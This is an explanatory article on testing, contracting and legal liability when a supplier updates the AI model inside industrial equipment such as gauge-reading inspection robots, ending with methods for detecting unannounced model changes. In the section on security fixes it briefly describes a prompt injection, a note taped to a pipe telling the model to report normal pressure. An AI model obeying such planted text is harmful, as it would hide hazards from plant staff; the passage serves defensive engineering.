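# Acceptance testing when a supplier updates the AI model inside safety-relevant equipment

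## What a model update changes when the machine stays the same

In acceptance testing, staff test equipment against criteria they set beforehand, and equipment that fails stays out of service. Most of this testing happens around delivery for ordinary machinery, because a pump that passed in March is still the same pump in June. But industrial machines increasingly contain a foundation model, a large AI model that one company trains on broad data and other companies adapt to many tasks. Developers keep changing these models. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can update it overnight without anyone touching the machine, and someone then has to decide whether the equipment may keep running.

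### What the model does inside the machine

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) divides the work of such models in robots into planning and control. A planning model breaks a task into steps and passes them to other software. A control model outputs motor commands, joint speeds or forces. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest Gemini Robotics model in November. This model controls the robot directly, using camera images and instructions in words. Many industrial uses are simpler, and the model only answers a question about a photograph for a person.

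For safety, a model's technical type matters less than what depends on its output. A model that advises staff can cause harm only if they act on a wrong answer or fail to act because no answer came.

A model can also control a machine that has independent protective layers, meaning safeguards that work without the model, such as a guard, a laser scanner that cuts motor power or a hardwired trip. The model may control only part of what the machine does. Engineers at Boston Dynamics, the maker of the four-legged robot Spot, let a Google model tidy a living room by directing Spot with a short list of commands: go to a place, take a picture, identify an object, grasp it, put it down. Spot's own software did the walking and handling. The engineers rightly point out that the short list keeps the robot's behaviour predictable, but the list isn't a protective layer. "Go to the front door" is a permitted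 command even when somebody is kneeling there, so that person's protection depends on a safeguard that stops the robot regardless of the command.

Finally, the model may itself perform a safety function, meaning one that is intended to reduce a risk and whose failure would increase that risk. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. This is a useful extra when other safeguards are in place. If a site relied on the halt to prevent injuries, each model update would amount to replacing a safety component.

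Some evidence supports caution about handing over control at all. Kube and colleagues assessed 324 object-manipulation models against 149 criteria for industrial use. A language model made most of the 48,276 judgements, and experts validated the method. Even the best-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria. The survey covers models that move robots, so it provides little evidence about how well a model reads a dial.

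### What an update can alter

A model update is any change by the supplier that can alter the model's outputs. People usually think first of the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. A supplier can replace all of them and keep the product name. For example, Google DeepMind based Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on its general model Gemini 3.0 Flash, while Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER*, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as the basis of the next version, ER 2.

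The weights can also stay put while other things move:

- **Instructions.** A standing text usually accompanies each image. The Boston Dynamics engineers found that an instruction as bare as "take a picture" did not produce the behaviour they expected, and that small changes in wording made the results noticeably better. Presumably small changes can make them worse too.
- **Image preparation.** Software crops, resizes and encodes a photograph before the model receives it. In November 2025 Google cut the number of tokens (the units in which a model takes in data) per input image from 1,290 to 258 in an image-editing model, which made editing cheaper. A similar saving in a gauge reader might cost it the fine tick marks.
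- **Output format.** On 6 May 2026 Google announced a new response structure for one of its programming interfaces. It became the default on 26 May, with removal of the old one set for 8 June. Site software that looks for a reading in the old place may find nothing there.
- **Speed.** From 15 December 2026 Google will send requests for its model Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to the copy of its notices in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Carbon can spend longer on complex tasks, so Google advises customers to review their timeouts. An answer that arrives after the timeout is a missing reading.
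- **Willingness to answer.** Google DeepMind asked two versions of its robotics model to point at objects in a picture, including a wheelbarrow that wasn't there. The older version pointed to one anyway and the newer one left it out. On a smeared dial, one version may return a number where another declines, and whether that helps depends on what the site does with a blank.

The model can change even when the customer's configuration file stays the same. In January 2026, Google switched two of its "latest" model names to different models, and since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

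Identical hardware does not keep the old test results valid, because those results described a specific combination of camera, lighting, image preparation, instructions, weights and site software. An engineer who replaces a bearing can often argue from the drawings that the brakes are unaffected. That argument rarely works for a neural network, since largely the same weights process every input. Training meant to improve the reading of sight glasses can change the reading of dials, and inspecting the weights won't reveal the change. Even an update that is better on average can produce negative flips, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong.

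Changes caused trouble in conventional software as well. The US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports on 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. It attributes 242 of them to software failures, and in 192 of those (79%) the defect was introduced by a change made after the software's first production and distribution. The data cover software from the 1990s. They include only recalls, not the changes that went well, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that a given update will fail. They are still a reason not to test thoroughly at launch and lightly afterwards.

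### Four parties and three kinds of test

The FDA holds device manufacturers responsible for making sure that bought-in software works in the use they have chosen for it. The supply chain for a foundation model usually involves more companies. The model supplier develops the model and issues its updates. The machine builder makes the equipment and sells it under its own name (EU law calls this company the manufacturer). The integrator combines the machine, model and site equipment into a working installation. The operator runs the equipment and employs the people near it. One company may have two of these roles, and the contract determines what each owes the others.

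The model supplier knows what changed but has never seen the site. The operator may not know that anything changed, despite knowing details of the site such as which gauge fogs up in winter.

Industry has two established acceptance tests, neither designed for model updates. In a factory acceptance test, the buyer's engineers watch the machine perform at the builder's factory before it ships. A site acceptance test takes place after installation, with the real lighting, network and equipment. Both check one version of the system against a requirement, normally once. Regression testing compares versions. Engineers run the old and new versions on a fixed set of cases, called the regression suite, and look for what has become worse. An updated model needs both kinds of testing, because it can meet the overall requirement after losing the ability to read one important gauge, or perform as well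 as the old version and still not be good enough.

### How Spot's gauge reader changed in April 2026

Boston Dynamics sells Orbit, the software that manages its Spot robots and the data they collect. Orbit's inspection service, AIVI-Learning, uses a model to answer plain-language questions about photographs Spot takes on its rounds, such as whether a door is open. In a webinar, the company's product managers described being able to update these models without updating the software of Orbit or Spot as an advantage. At the time, the service used a series of models that Boston Dynamics hosted itself, according to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update*.

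On 8 April 2026 Boston Dynamics moved all customers enrolled in AIVI-Learning to a service running on Gemini and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning, roughly the ability to reason about physical scenes). It added gauge reading to the service and promised higher accuracy on digital displays, sight glasses and levers. It also advertised "Zero-Downtime Upgrades", meaning that it continuously updates the models in the cloud and customers don't have to run software updates or schedule downtime. The announcement doesn't offer customers notice before an upgrade or the option to stay on an older version.

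The new model had been answering customers' inspection questions for six days when the public learned about it. The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics and Google Deepmind are using Gemini to make Spot smarter* (2026) dates the partnership's announcement to 14 April. Graesser and Xu published Google DeepMind's test results the same day in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (2026).

Graesser and Xu give these success rates for reading instruments: 23% for the previous version, ER 1.5; 67% for Gemini 3.0 Flash; 86% for ER 1.6; and 93% for ER 1.6 with "agentic vision". With agentic vision, the model zooms in on the dial, marks points on it, runs a short program to work out proportions and intervals, and then interprets the result. Some secondary reports give the top figure as 98%, but Google DeepMind's own chart has 93%.

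Successive versions came quickly. The dates below are from Google's release notes for developers.

| Version | Released | Shutdown date | Notice of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 25 September 2025 | 30 April 2026 | 16 days |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 14 April 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 32 days |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 30 July 2026 | – | – |

A company calling Google's interface directly therefore had 16 days to test ER 1.6 before ER 1.5 became unavailable. Boston Dynamics may have its own arrangement with Google, so the table doesn't show which version AIVI-Learning has used since the end of August.

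The 93% figure doesn't establish whether the model is good enough for a particular site, partly because Google DeepMind compared ER 1.6 with other Google models, not with the models Boston Dynamics had been using. A customer therefore cannot tell from the scores whether its own inspections got better on 8 April. The post also leaves out how close a reading had to be to count as a success. The test changed with the next release, ER 2, which Hansen and Xu tested on ten types of instrument, including rulers and liquid thermometers, so its score is a poor guide to progress on pressure gauges.

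An average score also doesn't show where a model got worse. Suppose a site ran Gemini 3.0 Flash before the update, and the published rates held for 100 of its gauges. The old version would misread 33 and the new one 7, but the old version might have read all 7 of those correctly. In Google DeepMind's own results on obeying physical safety constraints, ER 1.6 did better than Gemini 3.0 Flash when the answer was a point on the image but worse when it was a box around an object.

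Boston Dynamics seems to share the general worry. Its speakers write in the description of Google Cloud's conference talk *Orbit AI learning* that they learned from experience in specialised environments that models need adapting to their domain before they perform reliably.

### Language models and safety decisions

The most direct official advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. In this voluntary guidance, the agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational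 technology, because it may not be reliable enough and can produce plausible but false information. The objection is to letting AI act alone on an answer that might be invented, so higher average scores don't remove it, though models have improved a good deal since.

Google DeepMind, the model supplier, takes a similar position. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, which sets out the model's intended uses and limits, tells users not to employ the company's robotics models for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. Yet the uses Boston Dynamics lists for AIVI-Learning include checking for dangerous spills and inspecting gauges to prevent critical failures. The two positions are compatible only if something else catches what the model misses. Otherwise, the operator's staff could be hurt, because they work next to the equipment.

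A site that keeps the model to an advisory role, as advised, still has a good deal to test. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely too heavily on AI can overlook critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skill of working without it. False alarms also distract people and add to their mental load. The agencies therefore want operators to know the expected rates of missed events and false alarms, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. A site also has to check that readings arrive in time and that it can fall back on a method without AI when performance drops below a set threshold. Most importantly, it has to confirm that the protective layers work without the model.

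The model can also gradually stop being only advisory without an update. If the robots do well for a year and the plant cancels its manual rounds, the plant then relies on the model alone to monitor some equipment, and an error that was once a nuisance becomes dangerous.

### A plant with 12 robots

In a hypothetical example, a chemical plant has 12 walking inspection robots, each of which reads 240 analogue gauges four times a day. The robot photographs each gauge and sends the photo, with a written instruction, to a foundation model on the supplier's servers, which returns a number. If the number is outside the limits for that gauge, the system reports it to the control room as advice, and staff there decide what to do. A separate hardwired trip protects the plant against overpressure and takes no input from the model.

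The fleet takes 11,520 readings a day. If the supplier's 93% accuracy held here, about 806 of them would be wrong. The consequences depend heavily on whether the errors are independent. If each reading had an independent 7% chance of error, a given gauge would be misread on all four rounds of a day only about once in 42,000 days, and the next round would usually correct a mistake. But if the errors came from the gauges themselves, such as from a scratched cover or an odd scale, the same 17 or so gauges on each robot's round could be misread every time, and more frequent rounds would not help.

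Now the supplier updates the model. One gauge has two scales, psi on the outside and bar on the inside, and its limit in the system is 150 psi. The old version always read the outer scale. The new version is more accurate on most dials, but it reads the inner scale on this one. When the pressure rises to 160 psi, the model returns 11, and the system compares 11 with 150 and reports nothing. This is a dangerous miss, an error that leaves a hazardous condition unreported. If the limit had been stored in bar and the new version had wrongly read the psi scale, the system would have raised a false alarm, which staff would have noticed within the day.

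If the pressure keeps climbing, the trip still acts. But it doesn't respond to the flow of cooling water or the level in a seal-oil tank, and for those gauges the report to the control room may be the only warning. If people's safety depends on such a report, the model is performing a safety function at that gauge, even if the paperwork doesn't call it one. The operator needs to check the list of gauges for such cases before the first update arrives.

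## Agreeing in advance who is responsible for what

An operator that has checked its gauges knows which readings people's safety depends on, but it doesn't control the model that produces them. The model supplier decides when the model changes, the machine builder usually has the contract with the supplier, and the integrator chose the camera settings and alarm limits. If these companies don't divide the work before the first update, they will have to do it while a shutdown date approaches.

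CISA and its partner agencies tell operators to define these roles and communicate them to the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator, partly to avoid confusion about responsibility after an incident. They leave the division of tasks to each project.

### One accountable company for each task

The table shows one way to divide the work at the chemical plant with 12 robots. The accountable company may pay someone else to do a task, but it answers for the result.

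| Task | Accountable | What it must do | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce | Model supplier | Give dated written notice before anything changes | The first sign of an update is a strange reading |
| Describe | Model supplier | State what changed, including instructions, image preparation and serving software | Nobody can tell which tests to repeat |
| Test the model alone | Machine builder | Run the old and new versions on the same gauge photographs | Each site has to discover the same fault for itself |
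| Test the installation | Integrator | Test with the plant's own cameras, network, limits and alarm display | A correct number arrives too late or in the wrong unit |
| Approve | Operator | Accept or refuse the update in writing | The update goes live because nobody objected |
| Monitor | Operator | Check readings against manual ones; count misses and false alarms | A misread gauge stays misread for months |
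| Report | Machine builder | Collect faults from all sites and pass them to the supplier, other customers and, where the law requires it, the authorities | A dangerous miss at one plant happens again at the next |
| Restore | Integrator | Return the installation to the last accepted version and its settings | Staff know the update is bad but can't undo it |

Other projects will assign some rows to different companies. For instance, an operator with its own AI engineers might take on the model testing. Each row should still list only one company, because two companies that share a task can each assume the other has done it.

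The supplier knows the model better, but the machine builder tests it here because the supplier's tests cover instruments in general, while the builder's robot reads particular kinds. The builder can also run the test once for all its customers. The operator approves the update because its staff work next to the equipment, and it can't hand that duty to a contractor. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer explain in *Smart but Safe* that German law requires employers to assess the risks of work equipment before using it and to review the assessment regularly. This requirement covers control software whose behaviour may change during operation.

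Suppose the plant had no such table when the supplier released the version that misreads the gauge with two scales. The supplier emails its notice to the address on the account, which belongs to a developer who has left the machine builder. The builder's software keeps working, so nobody there investigates. The integrator's contract ended at handover. Nobody tells the operator about the update, and the control room gets no report when the pressure reaches 160 psi. None of the four companies has broken an agreement. Two simple measures would have helped: a shared mailbox that several people read, and a rule that no update goes live without written approval.

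### Two precedents from safety engineering

Engineers have long had to build safe systems from parts that other companies design. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires component suppliers to provide a safety manual. For software, the manual identifies the exact configuration and lists known faults, limits on use and compatibility with earlier releases. The integrator must stay within those limits or justify departing from them.

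ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, adds a development interface agreement, which the carmaker and its supplier negotiate at the start of a project. In it, they name their safety managers, divide the safety activities between the two companies and list the documents they will exchange.

The safety manual suits a foundation model better than the interface agreement does, because the maker sells the model to thousands of customers it will never meet. But a manual is only as good as the development process behind it, and suppliers don't generally develop these models to IEC 61508. The nearest thing they publish is a model card, which lacks the evidence a safety engineer would need to rely on the component. Two parties can sign an interface agreement without that evidence. The responsibility table above is in effect a short interface agreement, extended to cover the years after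 delivery.

A machine builder can both negotiate an interface agreement with the model supplier and write its own manual for the gauge reader, stating which dials the builder has tested the reader on, at what distance and in what light. The manual has to include the model's version number, and every update makes the manual out of date until someone has checked it again.

### What to put in the contract

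CISA and its partners list six things that operators should demand from vendors:

- explicit details of the AI features in the product, written into the contract
- an inventory of the software, including where the models come from and who hosts them
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on how the vendor may use the plant's data
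- an answer on whether the product can run on site, or without a constant connection to the vendor
- conditions for switching AI features on and off, with the operator in control

The third demand is unusually useful because ordinary vulnerability notices cover security holes, and a misread dial isn't one. The fifth matters for updates because a model on the plant's own server changes only when someone there changes it. But the list doesn't include advance notice of a model update or the right to stay on the old version, so an operator could secure all six points and still find a new model reading its gauges without warning.

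The contract should first specify a pinned model version, which stays fixed until the customer chooses to change it. The pin has to cover everything that can alter a reading, not only the weights. It also helps if the supplier returns an exact version identifier with every reading, so that the plant can store the two together and later check which version read which gauge.

The notice a customer should ask for depends on how long its tests take. Suppose the plant needs a week to work out what the change could affect, a week to compare the versions on stored photographs, two weeks to feed live photographs to the new version without using its answers, and a week to review the results. That is 35 days if nothing goes wrong. Google's 16 days' notice for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 32 days for ER 1.6 would both have been too short. A plant that finds a fault on day 20 needs time for a correction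 and a second round of tests, so 90 days would be a more sensible request. The customer needs access to both versions throughout that period, with enough capacity to run them side by side.

The right to refuse an update or go back to the old version is of little use once the supplier has retired that version. ER 1.5 was available for 217 days and ER 1.6 for 139, whereas a plant expects to keep a robot for years. When the customer accepts a version, the contract should fix the earliest date on which the supplier can retire it. The contract should also specify what happens if the new version fails and the supplier retires the old one anyway. For example, the operator might be entitled to stop paying while its staff go back to reading gauges by hand.

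The change description should identify which parts of the system changed and give the supplier's results for the old and new versions on the same test, including any category in which the new version did worse. A description such as "general quality improvements" doesn't help the customer choose tests. Suppliers may withhold some details as trade secrets. For such cases, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests confidentiality agreements, or a trusted third party that checks the information without passing it on. It also recommends that suppliers tell customers about updates without being asked, because customers can't ask about a change they don't know about.

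Incident notices need a deadline in hours and a recipient who is on duty when they arrive. They should cover faults at other customers using the same model, as Schnurr also proposes. If a refinery elsewhere finds that the new version confuses bar and psi, the chemical plant should hear about it before the same error affects its own gauge readings.

### What suppliers publish

Most customers start from the supplier's standard terms, which offer much less than this. Google's general terms for its programming interfaces have long barred uses where failure could lead to death, personal injury or environmental damage. Its model card for ER 1.6 also excludes safety-critical work. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies more narrowly prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. A gauge reader that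 only advises the control room could comply with that rule.

OpenAI has offered dated model versions that customers can select by name. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, which is nearly four times what users of ER 1.5 got but still short of 90 days. That promise doesn't cover smaller changes to a model that stays in service, and none of these provisions lets a customer refuse an update indefinitely. Suppliers revise these documents, so the operator should keep a dated copy of the terms that applied when it accepted each version.

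If the report from the seal-oil tank is the only warning staff will get, the plant probably breaches the supplier's terms by using a model that the supplier excludes from safety-critical work. The breach may go unnoticed until after an accident, when the supplier's lawyers look for one. The plant can give that tank an independent level alarm or find a supplier that accepts this use.

### What the AI Act requires of suppliers

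The EU's AI Act gives some customers a right to the supplier's help. *Article 25*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system (roughly, the company that sells it under its own name) and any company that supplies a model or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act.

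Another paragraph covers companies that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by changing its purpose. The original provider must give them technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. That list would also work well in any contract. But the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

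This scheme largely no longer applies to machinery. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of laws called Section B. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems in products on that list, and Article 25 isn't one of them. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation itself, to apply by 2 August 2028. The omnibus requires these to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight, as well as its articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, but not Article 25.

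A machine builder will therefore have to prove a system's accuracy and monitor it for years without a matching legal right to help from the company that makes the system's main component. For example, Schnurr points out that a company using a model over an interface typically can't see the supplier's logs. The builder needs a contract to get them, because after an accident they might be the only record of which version of the model produced the output.

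The Commission could still try to close the gap, since the omnibus requires protection consistent with the AI Act. But its new rules will go into an annex of health and safety requirements for machinery, which seems an awkward place for duties on a company that doesn't sell machinery. The omission is odd because the omnibus strengthened Article 25 for everyone else, adding AI models to the list of supplies that need an agreement and making breaches punishable with fines. Article 25 may still cover some equipment at a chemical plant, because the laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres remain in Section A, but it won't apply to AI in those products until August 2028.

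The European Commission's *Article 53* still applies after the move, because it covers the supplier of a general-purpose model, not the machine. It requires the supplier to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that want to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

However, the required minimum is limited. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists items such as intended tasks, release date, input and output formats, size limits and information on the training data. It does not include advance notice of changes or a comparison with the previous version. Evaluation results are in a separate set of documents, which the supplier gives to the authorities on request. Article 53 also exempts many open-source models from the documentation duty. A plant that runs an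 open-source model on its own server fully controls the version but may receive less documentation.

### Security fixes that arrive with new behaviour

An operator that refuses every update will eventually refuse a security fix. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, to deliver security updates separately from updates that change functions. Its recitals also state that automatic updates can disrupt operations in industrial settings.

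A security fix is easy to separate from other changes when the flaw is in the login software, but much harder when it is in the model. Suppose someone tapes a note to a pipe telling the model to report normal pressure, and the model does so. If the supplier retrains the model to ignore such notes, the retraining also changes the weights it uses to read the dials, so the customer can't get the security fix without a change to the gauge reader. The qualifier "where technically feasible" allows for such cases.

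It is also unclear how far the Act covers a hosted model. It covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, but only if the manufacturer designed the software or had it developed under its own responsibility. A general model that the builder rents from another company may therefore not be covered. The contract should provide for separate delivery where possible and define a fast procedure for cases where it isn't. At the plant, the operator might run a short test within a day on the gauges that would be most dangerous to misread, and have staff read them by hand until the full test is complete.

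### Who pays if someone gets hurt

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product however the customer receives it, including over the cloud. An injured person could therefore bring a claim over a defective hosted model.

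Under the old rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect arose after it sold the product. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from a software update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a product stays within that control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates itself or through someone else. A manufacturer that lets its model supplier update robots in the field can therefore be liable for a defect that didn't exist at delivery.

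The model supplier may also be liable. According to Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026), the German draft covered makers of components that caused the damage if they had consented to the components being integrated into the product, and connected digital services can count as components. A supplier whose terms exclude safety-critical work might argue that it never consented to that use. Courts have not yet decided how far they will accept this argument. Contract terms can't take away an injured person's rights under the directive, but the companies can agree among themselves who reimburses whom.

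The directive does little to cover the operator's own losses. Only natural persons can claim, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If a dangerous miss leads to a fire, an injured technician may have a claim against the builder and the supplier, but the company that owns the plant can't use the directive to recover the cost of a compressor or three weeks of lost production. It has to rely on its contracts, its insurance and ordinary national law. Standard cloud terms often cap the supplier's liability at an amount related to the fees, which would probably cover only a small part of such losses.

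EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany has since finished too, publishing its act on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson, although its government said it would meet the deadline. Where a country is late, its courts will mostly have to keep applying the old law to claims between private parties.

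The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December. Robots already at the plant initially remain under the old rules, but Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new ones. Each model update could therefore raise the question of which rules apply, so the operator's approval records should include the date each version entered service.

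The records also matter in court. In Germany, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A&O Shearman reports that parliament extended disclosure to third parties such as suppliers and software providers. However, they may withhold trade secrets, and the court doesn't presume a defect if they fail to disclose evidence. A machine builder that never obtained a change description could therefore have to defend an update it can't explain.

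US law is less uniform. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. Workers' compensation laws usually prevent injured employees from suing their employer for negligence, which gives them a reason to sue the machine builder or its suppliers instead.

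### Should the supplier or the integrator answer for an update?

The argument for making the supplier responsible is that it controls when the model changes and can compare versions before anyone else sees them. One test by the supplier can protect thousands of sites, while an integrator with ten employees can't inspect the weights or keep an old version running. If the supplier bears none of the losses from a bad update, it also has little reason to slow down.

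The opposing argument is that only people who know the plant can tell how dangerous an error would be. Misreading bar as psi is a nuisance on one gauge and a danger on another. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer describe a 2015 accident at Volkswagen's Baunatal plant that supports this argument. A robot crushed an outside technician who was setting it up inside its protective fence. They attribute the robot's unexpected movement to a configuration error and conclude that responsibility can't rest with the manufacturer alone. The robot followed a fixed program, so the accident isn't evidence about model updates, but it does show that safety can depend heavily on what happens on site.

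Schnurr fears that broad or uncertain duties would lead suppliers to withhold their models from high-risk uses. He would limit the duties under Article 25 to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. The think tank that published his paper acknowledges support or input from members including Microsoft and Apple, which have an interest in the question, though it states that the views are his own. He would not let a supplier rely on a disclaimer if it markets its model for high-risk work, or knows of the use and accepts it. This exception is only a proposal, but if lawmakers adopted something like it for machinery, a supplier that advertised its model's ability to protect people near a robot would find it harder to exclude safety-critical work in its terms.

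The companies can resolve much of the dispute by dividing responsibility by task. The supplier should announce and describe each change and keep the old version available, because nobody else can. The companies that know the hazard should decide whether to use the new version at a particular gauge. This is harder when the supplier refuses to describe the change. The integrator's knowledge of the hazard doesn't make up for not knowing what changed, so the operator should treat the update as an entirely new model and run the full set of tests.

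A plant with 12 robots has little bargaining power with a company that has a billion users, but the machine builder, which buys for hundreds of sites, has more. If the builder can't get a pinned version either, it can run an open model on its own servers and control the updates itself. Failing that, the plant can still use the service for gauges where a wrong reading would only mean a second look, and keep sending people to read the others.

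## Finding out what changed and what it affects

Even with a good contract, a supplier's notice may not arrive or may leave something out, so the operator needs its own way to check which version of the model is reading its gauges. Once it knows what changed, it can work out which earlier test results still hold.

### Which version is running

A model's name is weak evidence of which model is running. Some names are aliases that the supplier points to whichever model it currently recommends. Google's "latest" names work this way, so a plant that uses one has accepted that its model will change. A pinned version usually has a date or number in its name, but that doesn't guarantee that the same model will keep answering. On 29 January 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.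 A customer who checked only the name in its own settings would have missed the change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting the switch from the model's answers and then finding it in Together AI's public changelog.

A model on the plant's own server is easier to identify. Staff can compute a hash of the model file, a short string that a standard algorithm such as SHA-256 derives from the file's entire contents. Changing a single bit changes the hash. Staff compare it with the supplier's published hash after downloading the file and again whenever the server starts. They should do the same for the instructions, the image-preparation code and the serving software, and record the processor type and driver version, which can also affect the outputs. A hash can't show how much changed, because a corrected typo and a complete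 retraining both produce a different string.

Nobody outside the supplier can hash the weights of a hosted model, and a version identifier stored with each reading shows only which version the supplier says it ran, so the only independent evidence is how the model behaves.

### Detecting a change nobody announced

If the plant sends the same photograph again and gets a different answer, the model has not necessarily changed. Most models choose their words partly at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that even without that randomness, the result can depend on which other requests the server is processing and which chip does the work. The plant therefore has to record the normal spread of answers first, then test whether later answers fit it.

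Suppose staff choose a stored photograph of a gauge whose needle sits just above 6.2 bar. On the day they accept the model, they send it the photograph 100 times, and it returns 6.2 in 80 runs and 6.3 in 20. A month later they send the photograph 50 times. If the model returns 6.2 in 38 runs and 6.3 in 12, a chi-squared test (a standard way to compare counts) gives a p-value of 0.57, meaning that an unchanged model would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. If the split is 25 and 25, the p-value is about 0.00016, or one in 6,000, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

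The alarm threshold has to suit how often the check runs. At the usual 5%, a daily check on an unchanged model would give about 18 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them. At 0.1%, they would get roughly one every three years.

Counting works for short answers such as a pressure. It fails for longer ones, such as a description of a leak, because the model rarely writes the same text twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, dealt with this using a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. The tester collects one set of answers from a trusted reference and another from the service, using the same prompts. The reference can be the same service at an earlier date. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which the two texts match, and then calculates:

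D = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the model is the same, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers within a set, so D is close to zero. To see how large D could get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets at random, recalculate D, and repeat many times. If the original D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester reports a change at the 5% significance level.

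The test had a median power of 77.4% with an average of 10 answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, so it typically caught an altered model about three times in four. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. The test was much weaker when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit weights. In summer 2024, Gao and her co-authors tried it on 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the services gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had published.

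Later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Some services return log probabilities, which measure how likely each possible next token was. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and watched for shifts in the average log probabilities. They estimate that this costs $0.14 a year per model at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. They found 37 suspected changes. None were in OpenAI's 19 services, which is some evidence that a supplier can keep a version unchanged for months. Most of the suspected changes remain unexplained. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, two providers didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new server hardware, and only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter,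 a marketplace for hosted models, returned log probabilities.

The method that detected the Together AI switch, from a 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues, requires only the model's answers. It uses inputs for which two answers are tied as the model's first choice. With randomness set to zero, a model normally gives the same answer every time, and a slight change in the weights usually doesn't alter that answer. When two answers are tied, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and a slight change is enough to make it give the same one every time. The study proved that as randomness approaches zero, small changes become undetectable with ordinary inputs but increasingly easy to detect with tied ones. The researchers found tied inputs for 78% of 131 services. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and identified lasting changes at eight, though the changelog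 directly confirmed only one.

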